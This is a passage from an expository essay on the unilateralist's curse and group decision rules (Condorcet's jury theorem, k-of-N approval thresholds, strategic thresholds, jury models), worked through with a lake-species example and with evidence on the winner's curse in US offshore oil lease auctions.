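An action that needs k approvals goes ahead exactly when the k-th highest estimate is above zero. This order statistic is the highest estimate when one approval is enough, the median when an odd-sized group decides by majority, and the lowest when everyone must agree. In the original example, the second-highest estimate was −0.8, so requiring two approvals would have kept the fish out of the lake.

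If each actor independently approves with probability p, the chance that exactly j of them approve is the number of ways to choose j actors from N, multiplied by p^j × (1 − p)^(N−j). Summing this from j = k to j = N gives the chance that the action goes ahead. The table shows the results for the five owners and the earlier pair of species, worth −$1 million and +$1 million to the district. Each owner has a 15.9% chance of approving the harmful species and an 84.1% chance of approving the good one.

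| Approvals required | Average error of the deciding estimate, in standard deviations | Chance of releasing the harmful species | Chance of missing the good species | Average gain from the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.16 | 57.8% | 0.01% | $421,000 |
| 2 | +0.50 | 18.1% | 0.3% | $816,000 |
| 3 | 0 | 3.1% | 3.1% | $938,000 |
| 4 | −0.50 | 0.3% | 18.1% | $816,000 |
| 5 | −1.16 | 0.01% | 57.8% | $421,000 |

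Requiring a second approval removes more than two-thirds of the risk from the harmful species, and the district misses the good one only about once in 360 times. Requiring a third cuts the remaining risk by a factor of six, but the district then misses the good species about ten times as often.

These figures assume that outvoted owners accept the result. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations that could each carry out a geoengineering project. Four agree to follow a majority vote, but the fifth intends to go ahead whatever the result. If four lake owners respected the vote and the fifth released any fish that looked good to them, the risk from the harmful species would rise from 3.1% to 17%, slightly more than if the district had only one owner.

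### Condorcet's theorem and its reverse side

Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, applies to a group voting between two options, one of which is correct. Suppose each voter has the same chance of being right, that chance is above 50%, and the votes are independent. Then the majority is more likely to be right in a larger group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), and the probability approaches 100% as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time with three voters, 68% with five and about 98% with 101.

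Adding two voters to an odd-sized group can change the result only if the group was split by a single vote and both new voters oppose its majority. They correct a wrong decision if both are right and overturn a correct one if both are wrong. When each voter is right 60% of the time, the new voters are 1.5 times as likely to correct a wrong decision as to overturn a correct one, because 60% is 1.5 times 40%.

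Voters can meet the second condition, that they are right more than half the time, without recognising any harmful action. If one action in 100 is catastrophic, an actor who approves everything is right 99% of the time, but a majority of such actors will approve every catastrophe. *Jury Theorems* (2021), an encyclopedia entry on Condorcet's result and its successors, therefore distinguishes between being right more than half the time overall and being right more than half the time in each kind of case. A majority vote protects against catastrophes only if the voters recognise most of the harmful actions.

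The lake owners meet this condition because their errors are as likely to be too high as too low. The ten laboratories failed it when nine of them estimated a 10% risk as 0.5%, so a vote would have approved the experiment by nine to one.

Bostrom and colleagues call the unilateralist's curse the "obverse" of Condorcet's theorem. Both follow from the share of owners who wrongly favour the harmful fish, which settles near 15.9% as the number of owners grows. Because that share is well below half, the majority in a large group will almost certainly reject the fish, but somebody will almost certainly release them if any owner can act alone. With nine owners, the chance of a harmful release is 0.7% under majority rule and 79% if any owner can act.

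Other rules besides majority also become more reliable as the group grows. As Sah and Stiglitz pointed out in their 1988 paper on committees, a group's decisions become perfect in the limit if the required share of approvals lies between the share of members who approve bad projects and the share who approve good ones. In the lake example, any fixed share between 15.9% and 84.1% works. The one-actor rule fails because the share it requires, 1/N, eventually falls below 15.9%. Unanimity fails because it requires 100%, which is too high if members sometimes reject good projects.

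### What extra reviews cost

Although majorities do so well, some organisations let one person approve a project and others require everyone to approve it. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) argued that an organisation's structure matters because it influences the errors people make and determines how those errors combine. Their later paper also accounted for the cost of reviewing projects.

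Reviewing stops at the first approval in a polyarchy, where any reviewer can accept a project, and at the first rejection in a hierarchy, where all must accept it. A committee in which everyone votes at once always needs every review. Suppose five reviewers each judge correctly 75% of the time, and half of the projects are good. The polyarchy and the hierarchy each need 2.2 reviews per project on average, while the committee needs five. But the committee's majority vote is correct 90% of the time, compared with 62% for the other two.

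Sah and Stiglitz showed that expensive reviews favour the polyarchy and the hierarchy over the committee. If reviews cost nothing, a committee that can choose its own k never does worse than either of them with the same number of reviewers, because it can match the polyarchy by setting k to 1 or the hierarchy by setting k to N. A company may well consider the cost of a few more opinions when deciding how to screen routine investments, but that cost is a weak reason to let one person take a risk that could harm millions.

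### The best number of approvals

Majority rule is best for the pair of species because the possible gain and loss are equal and each owner is equally good at recognising both. In other cases, we can find the best k by treating each vote as evidence.

Suppose each of N actors votes honestly and independently, and is right 75% of the time about both good and harmful actions. An approval is then three times as likely if the action is good (75%) as if it is harmful (25%), so it triples the odds that the action is good. A rejection divides the odds by three. Approvals and rejections therefore cancel one for one, and only the difference between their numbers matters. If k actors approve, that difference is 2k − N.

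Going ahead is worthwhile if the odds that the action is good are greater than the ratio of the harm to the benefit. Let r be each actor's accuracy. The condition is:

[r ÷ (1 − r)]^(2k − N) × prior odds that the action is good > harm ÷ benefit

Taking logarithms and solving for k gives:

k > N/2 + [ln(harm ÷ benefit) + ln(prior odds against)] ÷ [2 × ln(r ÷ (1 − r))]

The best k is the smallest whole number that satisfies this. Nitzan and Paroush (1984) derived the rule as a special case of a broader theorem in *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision*. Their other paper of that year, *Are qualified majority rules special?*, uses the same approach to explain why groups might require more than a simple majority to change the status quo.

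Suppose there are nine actors, the action is equally likely to be good or harmful, and the harm would be 100 times the benefit. The prior odds are even, so their logarithm is zero. The threshold is then 9/2 + ln 100 ÷ (2 × ln 3), or about 6.6, so seven of the nine should have to agree. A vote of seven to two makes the odds 3^5, or 243 to 1, that the action is good, while six to three makes them only 27 to 1.

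The next table shows what happens under different rules if a good action gains $1 million and a harmful one costs $100 million.

| Approvals required out of nine | Chance that a harmful action goes ahead | Chance that a good action goes ahead | Average gain per proposed action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.5% | over 99.9% | −$45.7 million |
| 5 | 4.9% | 95.1% | −$1.97 million |
| 6 | 1.0% | 83.4% | −$83,000 |
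| 7 | 0.13% | 60.1% | $233,000 |
| 8 | 0.01% | 30.0% | $145,000 |
| 9 | 0.0004% | 7.5% | $37,000 |

A simple majority would be worse than a ban here, even though it decides correctly 95% of the time. Unanimity is better than a ban, but it blocks more than 90% of the good actions.

The number of actors appears only in the first term of the formula. The best rule therefore requires 2.1 votes more than half whether there are nine actors or 900, so the required percentage gets closer to a simple majority as the group grows. Nine actors need 78% approval, 25 need 60% (15 votes), and 101 need 52% (53 votes). Larger groups also decide much better. With 25 actors, about 97% of good actions go ahead and only about 0.02% of harmful ones.

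A group of fewer than five actors should turn the action down without voting, because even four approvals out of four make the odds only 81 to 1, which is not enough. Nitzan and Paroush give the general condition for ignoring advisers: even their unanimous advice could not outweigh the stakes and the prior odds.

The number of extra votes needed depends heavily on the actors' accuracy. If the nine actors were right 90% of the time, six approvals would be enough. If they were right only 60% of the time, even unanimous approval would make the odds only 38 to 1, which is too low. The prior matters less. If only one proposed action in ten were good, nine actors with 75% accuracy would need eight approvals instead of seven.

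"Half of N" in the formula depends on the actors being equally good at recognising good and harmful actions. The lenient reviewers approve 90% of good projects and 40% of bad ones. An approval from one of them multiplies the odds that a project is good by 2.25, but a rejection divides those odds by six, because a lenient reviewer seldom rejects a good project. More than two approvals are therefore needed to offset each rejection, and in a large group the best rule requires about 69% of the votes. For the strict reviewers, who approve 60% of good projects and 10% of bad ones, it requires about 31%. Sah and Stiglitz likewise found that as a committee grows, the best k rises by one for every two new members if the two kinds of error are equally common, and faster if members are more likely to approve a bad project than to reject a good one.

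All of this assumes that people vote according to their own judgment. *Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?* (Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich, 2002) showed that if voters reason strategically, honest voting is rational only when the group already uses the best k.

### Counting votes or averaging estimates

A vote records only whether an estimate is above zero. The owners could instead average their estimates and release a species if the average is above zero. The table compares the rules for the original range of species, whose values and errors each average zero with a standard deviation of $1 million. The figures are average gains per species in thousands of dollars.

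| Rule | Three owners | Five owners |
|---|---|---|
| Any one can act | 257 | 211 |
| One owner decides for all | 282 | 282 |
| Majority vote | 332 | 352 |
| Pooled estimates | 345 | 364 |
| Perfect knowledge | 399 | 399 |

The majority's payoff for three owners follows from figures already given. A species passes under as many of the three rules as it has approvals. With two approvals, for example, it passes under k = 1 and k = 2. The payoffs of the three rules must therefore add to three times what a single owner earns, or $846,000. The one-actor rule (k = 1) and unanimity (k = 3) earn $257,000 each, so the majority rule (k = 2) earns the remaining $332,000.

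Averaging three estimates reduces the typical error from $1 million to $577,000, while taking their median reduces it to $670,000. With these distributions, the payoff from pooling N estimates is $399,000 × √(N/(N + 1)), or $345,000 for three owners. Majority voting achieves about four-fifths of what three owners could gain by pooling their estimates instead of letting one of them decide. Bostrom and colleagues' graph for five agents also shows majority voting close to the all-knowing ideal.

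Pooling does better than voting because it uses the size of each estimate. If two owners expect a species to gain the district $100,000 and $200,000 and the third expects a loss of $1.5 million, a vote approves the species by two to one, but the average estimate is a loss of $400,000. With normal errors, the average is the better guide. But if the third owner has misplaced a decimal point, the vote is better, because the absurd estimate counts as only one vote.

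Voting can work better than averaging when errors have heavy tails. With normal errors, a large group that votes does about as well as a group 64% of its size that averages its estimates. If the errors follow Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, the voting group does as well as an averaging group about 1.6 times its size. So people judging a risk may lose little by voting, and could even gain, when their estimates could be wrong by orders of magnitude.

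### Voters with unequal skill

If some actors are more accurate than others, a plain vote count wastes information. Nitzan and Paroush proved that the best rule gives each independent vote a weight of ln(r ÷ (1 − r)), where r is now that voter's accuracy. The weights are 0.41 for someone who is right 60% of the time, 1.10 for 75% and 2.94 for 95%. A voter who is right exactly half the time gets no weight, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so the group should count that person's approval as a reason to hold back.

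One expert should sometimes decide alone. Suppose the stakes and prior odds are even, and a group has one member who is right 95% of the time and four who are right 65% of the time. The four have a weight of 0.62 each, or 2.48 together, which is less than the expert's 2.94, so the expert is more likely to be right even if all four disagree. A simple majority of the five would be right only 86% of the time, so giving everyone an equal vote would almost triple the rate of mistakes. A fifth such colleague would raise the combined weight to 3.10, and the group should then overrule the expert if all five disagreed.

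Adding weaker members can thus make a simple majority worse, contrary to Condorcet's theorem, but it cannot harm a correctly weighted vote. The correct weights are hard to know, especially for rare or unprecedented risks, where there are few past decisions from which to measure anyone's accuracy. A group that gives most of the weight to the wrong person again depends on one actor's error.

### When everyone has read the same report

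Shared errors make the one-actor rule safer, as with the 12 developers, but they make majority rule and unanimity more dangerous. The table gives the chance that the five lake owners release the harmful species when each owner's chance of a mistake stays at 15.9%.

| Share of the error variance that is common to all owners | Any one can act | Majority | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 3.1% | 0.01% |
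| Half | 41% | 11% | 1.5% |
| All | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |

Shared errors weaken a unanimity rule the most. When half of the variance in the owners' errors is shared, all five owners are about 150 times as likely to approve a harmful species as when their errors are independent. Under majority rule, adding owners would help only a little. Even with thousands of owners, the majority would release the species whenever the shared part of the error was above $1 million, which would happen 7.9% of the time.

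A secret ballot does not solve this, because it only stops voters from influencing each other. *Jury Theorems* describes a version of Condorcet's theorem that allows for shared evidence. Larger groups still do better, but their accuracy approaches a limit set by how often that evidence supports the right answer. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a result of this kind and concluded that large crowds are "fallible but better than small groups". Discussion before a vote makes members' votes less independent by giving them more evidence in common, but it usually also makes each member more accurate.

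The formula for the best k also has to change when actors share evidence, because it treats every approval as new evidence. Suppose the shared evidence has a 2% chance of misleading everyone into approving any given harmful action. Unanimous approval is then at most 50 times as likely for a good action as for a harmful one. If the prior odds are even and the harm is 100 times the benefit, the actors need odds of more than 100 to 1, which no number of approvals can provide. Nine independent actors could have gone ahead on a vote of seven to two, but 900 who relied on the same report should hold back even if they all approve.

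## Does the problem disappear if every actor allows for it?

Voting and pooling estimates work only if the actors know of one another, communicate and accept the result. Actors who can do none of this can still allow for the curse privately, by asking what must be true of everyone else's estimates for their own decision to make a difference.

### Bidding as if you had already won

A rational bidder estimates what an object is worth assuming that its bid wins, and bids no more than that. Economists call this bid shading. Suppose the oil company that estimated a tract at $11.2 million has a typical error of $1 million and knows little else about the tract. If all five companies bid by the same rule, the company with the highest estimate wins, and that estimate is on average $1.16 million too high. The company should therefore value the tract at about $10.04 million, and it can calculate this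 before seeing any rival's bid.

Bostrom and colleagues apply the same reasoning to actors. A lake owner's decision matters only if no other owner releases the fish, because otherwise the fish will be in the lake anyway. The owner should therefore estimate the value of the fish on the assumption that no one else will release them.

The answer can differ greatly from the owner's estimate. Suppose again that the species' true values average zero, and that both the values and the errors have a standard deviation of $1 million. After shrinkage, the owner who estimated +$0.2 million expects a gain of $100,000. But if the other four are naive, they hold back only when their estimates are negative. Given four negative estimates, the owner should expect a loss of about $750,000. A strategic actor in this position would leave the fish alone without seeing anyone else's figures.

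### The adjusted threshold

If everyone reasons this way, holding back no longer implies a negative estimate, since the owners also turn down some species that look good to them. Bostrom and colleagues therefore looked for the best threshold T for all the actors to share. Each acts only if their estimate is above T, and the group earns:

average of V × [1 − F(T − V)^N]

This is the earlier payoff formula with the threshold moved from zero to T. Raising T slightly changes the outcome only when one owner's estimate is right at the threshold and all the others are below it. T is too low if the species released in those cases do harm on average, and too high if they do good. At the best threshold, the expected value of a release in those cases is zero.

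For two owners, the calculation is short. An estimate of T is worth T/2 after shrinkage. Given that estimate, the other owner's estimate has a mean of T/2 and a standard deviation of √1.5. Learning that it is below T lowers the expected value, and the two effects cancel when:

T/2 = 0.408 × φ(0.408T) ÷ Φ(0.408T)

Here φ is the height of the normal curve at a given point, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. The solution is T = 0.54. The owner's estimate of $540,000 suggests a gain of $270,000, and the other owner's silence lowers the expected gain by the same amount. Larger groups need numerical integration, and Bostrom and colleagues give a threshold of 1 for four actors.

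The next table shows the thresholds in millions of dollars and the average gains per species in thousands.

| Number of owners | Best threshold | Average gain, naive owners | Average gain, all using the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 282 | 282 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 282 | 308 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 257 | 320 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 233 | 327 |
| 5 | 1.13 | 211 | 332 |
| 10 | 1.51 | 144 | 345 |
| 100 | 2.49 | 25 | 367 |

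Extra owners now help instead of doing harm. With five owners, the chance of releasing a species that does $1 million of damage falls from 58% to 8%, and the district fails to release one that does $1 million of good only 5% of the time. Larger groups do better because their largest error is more predictable. About 95% of the time, the highest of 100 estimates is between $1.8 million and $3.5 million too high, so a threshold can allow for most of the error.

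The owners would still do better if they communicated. Five owners who vote earn $352,000 per species, and about 70 owners who don't communicate do as well as five who pool their estimates.

### Why no actor gains by breaking ranks

A set of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if nobody can do better by changing only their own. Armstrong proved in 2012 that the best shared strategy is a Nash equilibrium if the actors want the same thing, are equally likely to see any given piece of evidence, and cannot communicate.

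The proof starts from the chance that nobody acts, which for any given set of observations is the product of the actors' separate chances of holding back. If one actor changes strategy while the rest keep theirs, the expected payoff therefore changes in proportion to the size of the change. Suppose all the actors follow the best shared strategy, and one could gain by switching to another. Making a small fraction of that switch would bring the same fraction of the gain, whichever actor made it. If all the actors made this small change together, their gains would add up, apart from much smaller effects from the changes interacting. The group would then have a shared strategy better than its best one, which is impossible, so no actor can gain by switching alone.

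McLennan (1998), in *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation*, used the properties of games with common interests to show that jury theorems about honest voters have counterparts for strategic voters. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, extended the result about shared strategies to any game in which all players receive the same payoff. They also showed that it holds approximately when the payoffs differ slightly or the strategy is slightly different from the local optimum.

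The theorem covers only changes by one actor at a time. Armstrong noted that a group might do better if it could assign different roles to its members. In one of Emmons and colleagues' examples, two identical self-driving taxis must serve two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. If the taxis must use the same strategy, the best they can do is each toss a coin, which serves both groups half the time. Neither taxi can improve on this alone, but if one always took the group going home and the other always took the group going to work, they would serve both groups every time.

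### A red light or a green light

The lake owners see a precise figure, but evidence is often cruder. Bostrom and colleagues imagine that each actor sees either a green light, which suggests going ahead, or a red one. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, works through a model of this kind, in which scientists decide whether to publish a dangerous discovery. Publication is equally likely to be good or harmful, the harm would be as large as the benefit, and each scientist's light is right 75% of the time.

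The model comes from work on juries. *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (1996) showed that voting on one's own evidence alone is not generally an equilibrium, even when everyone wants the same result. In *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer studied juries that must be unanimous to convict. A single vote can acquit, so voting to acquit is like acting unilaterally. A juror's vote matters only if all the others vote to convict, which is evidence of guilt. Jurors who lean towards innocence will therefore sometimes vote to convict. Laboratory juries behaved roughly this way in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*.

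Suppose there are 15 scientists and each plans to publish on seeing a green light. A scientist who sees green changes the outcome only if the other 14 all saw red. In that case, the green light cancels one red, and each of the remaining 13 red lights triples the odds that publication is harmful. Those odds are then 3^13 to one, or about 1.6 million to one, so the scientist should stay silent. Publishing whenever one sees green is therefore not an equilibrium.

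Universal silence isn't an equilibrium either. If the others would never publish, their silence carries no information, so a scientist with a green light has a 75% chance of being right and should publish.

Scientists who all follow the same strategy must therefore randomise. Let g be the chance that a scientist with a green light publishes. Each scientist stays silent with probability 1 − 0.25g if publication is harmful and 1 − 0.75g if it is good. A decisive scientist with a green light is indifferent when the evidence from the light and from the 14 silent colleagues balances:

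3 × [(1 − 0.75g) ÷ (1 − 0.25g)]^14 = 1

This gives g = 14.5%, the post's figure of about 15%. The table compares the result with other rules.

| Rule for 15 scientists | Chance that a harmful paper appears | Chance of missing a good one |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone publishes on a green light | 98.7% | Almost zero |
| Everyone publishes on a green light 14.5% of the time | 43% | 18% |
| One scientist decides for all | 25% | 25% |
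| Majority vote | 1.7% | 1.7% |

As the number of scientists grows, the chance that someone publishes a harmful paper approaches about 42% if they follow the strategic rule and 100% if they are naive. The post's title is fair as a comparison with naive actors, but 15 strategic scientists still make the wrong decision about 30% of the time on average, compared with 25% for one scientist deciding for all of them. Leaving the decision to one person is also an equilibrium, but the scientists need a way to choose that person.

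The error rates depend heavily on the stakes. If the damage from a harmful paper is twice the benefit of a good one, a large group of strategic scientists publishes 18% of harmful papers and misses 54% of good ones. If the damage is more than three times the benefit, one green light is not enough to justify publishing, even for a scientist working alone, so nobody publishes.

### Why some of the risk remains

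The randomising comes from having only two signals. Duggan and Martinelli (1998), in *A Bayesian Model of Voting in Juries*, gave each juror a signal from a continuous range. There is then an equilibrium in which jurors vote by comparing their signal with a cutoff, like the lake owners' threshold, and typically only a juror whose signal is exactly at the cutoff is indifferent between the two votes.

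However, finer signals alone do not remove the risk. In one of Duggan and Martinelli's examples, the signals vary continuously, but there is a limit to how strongly they can favour innocence. If the most favourable signal is three times as likely from an innocent defendant as from a guilty one, and both mistakes matter equally, their formulas imply that a jury needing unanimity to convict acquits 42% of guilty defendants and convicts 19% of innocent ones, whatever its size. A large group of scientists with red and green lights makes the corresponding mistakes at the same rates, because a green light is three times as likely when publication is good as when it is bad.

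The strength of the best possible evidence for acting therefore determines how much risk remains. Call it L, the number of times likelier that evidence is when the action is good than when it is harmful. In a very large group, each actor goes ahead only on evidence of about this strength, and only rarely. If an average of m actors would take a harmful action, L × m would take a good one. The chances that nobody acts are then close to e^(−m) and e^(−Lm). With even prior odds and equal stakes, a decisive actor is indifferent when L × e^(−Lm) = e^(−m), so m = ln L ÷ (L − 1), and:

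chance of the harmful action = 1 − L^(−1/(L − 1))

| Strongest evidence for acting (L) | Chance that someone takes the harmful action | Chance that nobody takes the good one |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 42% | 19% |
| 9 | 24% | 8% |
| 100 | 4.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 0.1% |

If there is no limit to how strong the evidence can be, the remaining risk can shrink to zero as the group grows. Duggan and Martinelli, in a 1999 version of their paper, gave a condition under which the chance of a mistake under unanimity stays above zero, and showed that the chance may vanish without that condition. In *Convergence results for unanimous voting* (2002), Martinelli showed that the risk vanishes under a condition equivalent to the one the economist Paul Milgrom found in 1979 for a single-object auction to combine all the bidders' information.

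Normal errors put no such limit on the strength of the evidence. For the two species worth +$1 million and −$1 million, an estimate of $3 million is about 400 times as likely for the good one as for the harmful one, and higher estimates are even stronger evidence. With heavy-tailed errors, an extreme estimate is more likely to be a blunder. If the errors follow Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation, the strongest evidence is an estimate of about $1.4 million, which is only about 34 times as likely for the good species as for the harmful one. Higher estimates are weaker evidence. Even a very large group of strategic owners would then release the harmful species about 10% of the time.

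### What each actor has to know

An owner needs to know roughly how many others could act. If there are ten owners but each believes there are two, they will use a threshold of $540,000 instead of $1.51 million, and the chance of releasing the harmful species will be 47% instead of 6%. If there are two owners but each believes there are ten, they will miss the good species 48% of the time instead of 10%.

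They also need to know how large their errors are. Suppose five owners use the threshold of $1.13 million, which is right for a typical error of $1 million, but their typical error is $2 million. They will release the harmful species 54% of the time instead of 8%.

The owners must also know how independent their errors are. If all five rely on the same report and have identical estimates, an owner learns nothing from the others' silence, and the right threshold is zero. With a threshold of $1.13 million, they would miss the good species 55% of the time instead of 16%. The threshold also depends on the prior, and should be higher if most species are harmful.

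Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that real actors are also likely to have different priors and only a rough idea of how many others there are. They doubt that people can usually do the calculation, partly because the value of an action is seldom a single, easily compared number. But even a crude correction can help. Without any correction, the ten owners who thought there were only two would have released the harmful species 82% of the time.

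### When only some actors correct

The threshold also assumes that everyone else uses it. The table shows what happens to the harmful species if some of the five owners remain naive and the rest keep to $1.13 million.

| Naive owners out of five | Chance of releasing the harmful species |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8% |
| 1 | 21% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 3 | 42% |
| 4 | 51% |
| 5 | 58% |

One naive owner more than doubles the risk, raising it above what it would be if a single owner decided for all five. The loss is smaller across the whole range of species, where the average gain falls from $332,000 to $307,000. That is still more than the $282,000 that one owner deciding for everyone would earn.

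A strategic owner who knows that the others are naive should be much more cautious than the table assumes. If the four naive owners all hold back, they have all made negative estimates, and the strategic owner would need an estimate of about $3.3 million to outweigh them. The strategic owner would therefore almost never release anything. This caution is the best response to the others' behaviour, but it lowers the chance that the harmful species gets released only from 58% to 50%, because any of the four naive owners can still release it.

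## Did oil companies overpay for drilling leases?

Companies bidding for offshore oil leases had to make the same correction as the lake owners, with millions of dollars at stake on each bid. The US government kept records of the bids and of what each tract later produced, so economists can check how well the companies did.

### How the sales worked

The US government owns the minerals under the sea between three and 200 miles from the coast. In 1954 it began selling drilling leases, usually offering more than 100 tracts at a time. Companies submitted a sealed bid for each tract they wanted. The highest bidder paid its bid and had five years to explore. If it found oil or gas, it also paid the government one-sixth of the revenue.

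*Empirical Implications of Equilibrium Bidding in First-Price, Symmetric, Common Value Auctions* (Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter, 2003) describes how companies prepared for sales of "wildcat" tracts, which are tracts in areas where nobody has drilled. Companies could not drill before the sale. Typically about six of them shared the $12 million cost of a seismic survey covering some 50 tracts, and each interpreted the data in its own way. A company would reject at least half of the tracts, pay for closer surveys of the rest, and bid on about 80% of those. Companies sent scouts to watch their rivals' exploration, and often tried to hide which tracts they wanted by also surveying ones they had already rejected. Their errors in estimating a tract's value therefore had a shared part, from the joint survey, and a private part, from their own interpretation and follow-up work.

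A tract has a nearly common value because oil sells for about the same price whoever pumps it. Drilling costs vary between companies, but that variation could hardly explain the gap between the top two bids. The highest bid averaged more than $6 million and the second-highest about $3 million, while an exploratory well cost only about $1 million.

Winners also seem to learn from the losing bids. *Information Design in Common Value Auction With Moral Hazard* (2026) reports that they are more likely to explore a tract when their rivals bid more for it. A winner would learn little from rivals' bids if each company's valuation depended only on its own costs. *Common Values, Unobserved Heterogeneity, and Endogenous Entry in US Offshore Oil Lease Auctions* (Compiani, Haile and Sant'Anna, 2019) notes that formal tests have been difficult because tracts differ in ways that researchers cannot observe.

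### The engineers' evidence

Capen, Clapp and Campbell began their 1971 article with the industry's poor returns. They wrote that the Gulf of Mexico had paid "something less than the local credit union", leaving out the years before 1950, when land was much cheaper. They concluded that a company should bid a smaller fraction of its estimate of a lease's value when it faces more rivals.

They also showed how widely companies' bids differed. According to Thaler, they reported that the highest bid from a serious competitor was commonly five to ten times the lowest, and sometimes 100 times. In the 1969 sale on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million. The winning bid was at least twice the second-highest on 77% of the tracts, and at least four times on 26%.

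These gaps do not prove that anyone overpaid, as Thaler acknowledged. The ratio between two bids shows how much the bidders disagreed, but not what the tract was worth. If every company in Alaska had bid a tenth as much, the winning bids would have totaled $90 million and the second-highest bids $37 million. The ratio on every tract would have been the same, even though the winners would have paid 90% less.

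The gaps do show how large a correction the companies needed. Capen told AAPG Explorer that the bids followed a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a normal curve. If five companies' estimates are independent and typically off by a factor of 2.8, the highest will usually be about twice the second-highest and 3.3 times the true value. A winner that bid 20% or 30% below its estimate would still typically have paid more than twice the true value.

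Walls found in *Winner's curse* that winning bids for deep-water tracts in the central Gulf have averaged more than double the next bid since 2010, and that in 2012 Statoil bid $126 million more than it needed to for one block. Walls calls the gap between the top two bids "overbid" and treats it as a sign that companies still risk the winner's curse. But a company can far outbid the runner-up without overpaying. In Walls's own example, a block with an assumed value of $30 million drew bids of $5.3 million and $3.2 million, so the winner bid 66% more than the runner-up but still paid less than a fifth of the assumed value.

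### What the leases returned

Walter Mead and two colleagues calculated the returns on 1,223 leases that the government sold in the Gulf between 1954 and 1969. As Thaler reports, 62% of the leases were dry, 16% produced something but lost money, and 22% made a profit. Discounted at 12.5% a year, the average lease lost $192,128. The leases as a group therefore earned less than 12.5% a year, but the companies may still have recovered what they spent.

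Thaler thought these returns must have been lower than the bidders expected, which would fit the milder version of the winner's curse. Oil had also risen from $3 to $35 a barrel between 1970 and 1981, so the returns would have been worse without this unpredictable windfall. Mead, Moesidjord and Sorensen (1986), however, described the returns as competitive in *Competition in Outer Shelf Oil and Gas Lease Auctions*. They argued that price controls and a windfall tax had probably kept the price companies received close to what they had expected. They also reported that the eight largest companies had earned less than the average.

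A normal return is hard to interpret because careful bidders competing against many careful rivals would earn one too. Industry averages also hide differences between companies.

Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau therefore looked at each company separately in *Information, Returns, and Bidding Behavior in OCS Auctions* (1987). They studied 1,200 leases off Louisiana and Texas from the same years. To exclude the windfall, they valued each tract's output at prices from the year the company bought the lease, and discounted it at 5% a year after inflation. On this basis, the average lease made a profit of $1.63 million in 1972 dollars, before the cost of surveys and overheads. The companies kept 23% of the value of the wildcat tracts, and the government got the rest.

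The next table shows some of their results, in millions of 1972 dollars. The last column gives the number by which each company would have had to multiply its actual bids to earn the most, if its rivals' bids had stayed the same.

| Company | Leases won | Average profit per lease won | Average profit if every bid had won | Best multiple of its bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell | 164 | 3.25 | 5.09 | 0.85 |
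| Standard Oil of California | 125 | 1.57 | 5.76 | 0.30 |
| Gulf | 64 | 4.52 | 4.64 | 0.75 |
| Forest | 57 | −0.17 | 3.81 | 1.10 |
| Texaco | 44 | −8.50 | −1.18 | 0.15 |
| Tenneco | 38 | 4.90 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Phillips | 33 | −2.76 | 2.56 | 0.00 |
| All bidders | 1,200 | 1.63 | 3.76 | – |

Companies generally did worse on the tracts they won than they would have done if they had won every tract they bid for. Some of the difference arises because losing bids are lower, but Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau thought it was too large for that to be the main reason. Phillips is a clear example of the selection effect. Its bids would have been profitable on average if they had all won, but it lost money on the ones that did. Texaco, which lost $374 million, had a more basic problem. It bid more than the average tract was worth, so it would have lost money even if all its bids had won.

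Of the 18 companies and groups in the study, 12 would have earned more by bidding less. Shell would have gained only 5%, but Standard Oil of California could have raised its profits from $196 million to $358 million by cutting its bids by 70%. These figures exaggerate what the companies could have achieved, because nobody could have known beforehand which multiple of a company's actual bids would earn the most. Picking that multiple afterwards is a case of the optimizer's curse, and one or two lucky tracts sometimes changed which multiple was best. Forest lost money although its bids were close to the best level, so it may just have been unlucky.

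Wildcat tracts with seven or more bidders lost money on average, as one would expect if companies ignored the winner's curse. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau found another explanation at least as plausible. Companies did not know how many rivals would bid on a given tract. A company that allowed for the usual three or four bidders would correct too much when only one bid and too little when eight did. Companies could therefore lose money on crowded tracts even if they bid sensibly overall.

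### Bidding against a company that has drilled next door

A company that owns a productive tract knows much more than its rivals about the tract beside it. Hendricks and Porter (1988), in *An Empirical Study of an Auction with Asymmetric Information*, tested whether the less-informed companies, the outsiders, understood this disadvantage. They studied 144 "drainage" tracts, which adjoin known deposits. These were worth $13.5 million on average, compared with $5.3 million for wildcat tracts.

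The outsiders roughly broke even, while the neighbours kept about 44% of the value of the drainage tracts. An outsider that trusted its own estimate would have lost money overall, because it would tend to win when the neighbour knew that the tract was poor. The outsiders lost money on the tracts where no neighbour bid and made money where they outbid one. A neighbour's failure to bid was evidence that the tract was poor, just as the other lake owners' inaction is evidence against introducing the fish.

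If the outsiders had stayed away, the neighbour could have bought every good tract at the minimum price, and any outsider could have profited by bidding slightly more. In equilibrium, outsiders bid often enough to push up the neighbour's bids and cautiously enough to break even, which is close to what happened. At least one outsider bid in 69% of the auctions.

Coordinated bidding also seems to have contributed to the neighbours' large profits. Of the 74 tracts with more than one neighbouring company, only 17 received bids from two or more neighbours. Hendricks, Porter and Spady (1989), in *Random Reservation Prices and Bidding Behavior in OCS Drainage Auctions*, extended the data to 1979 and found almost the same pattern of participation and winning, even though oil prices had soared and many new companies had begun bidding on wildcat tracts.

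### Telling naive bids from careful ones

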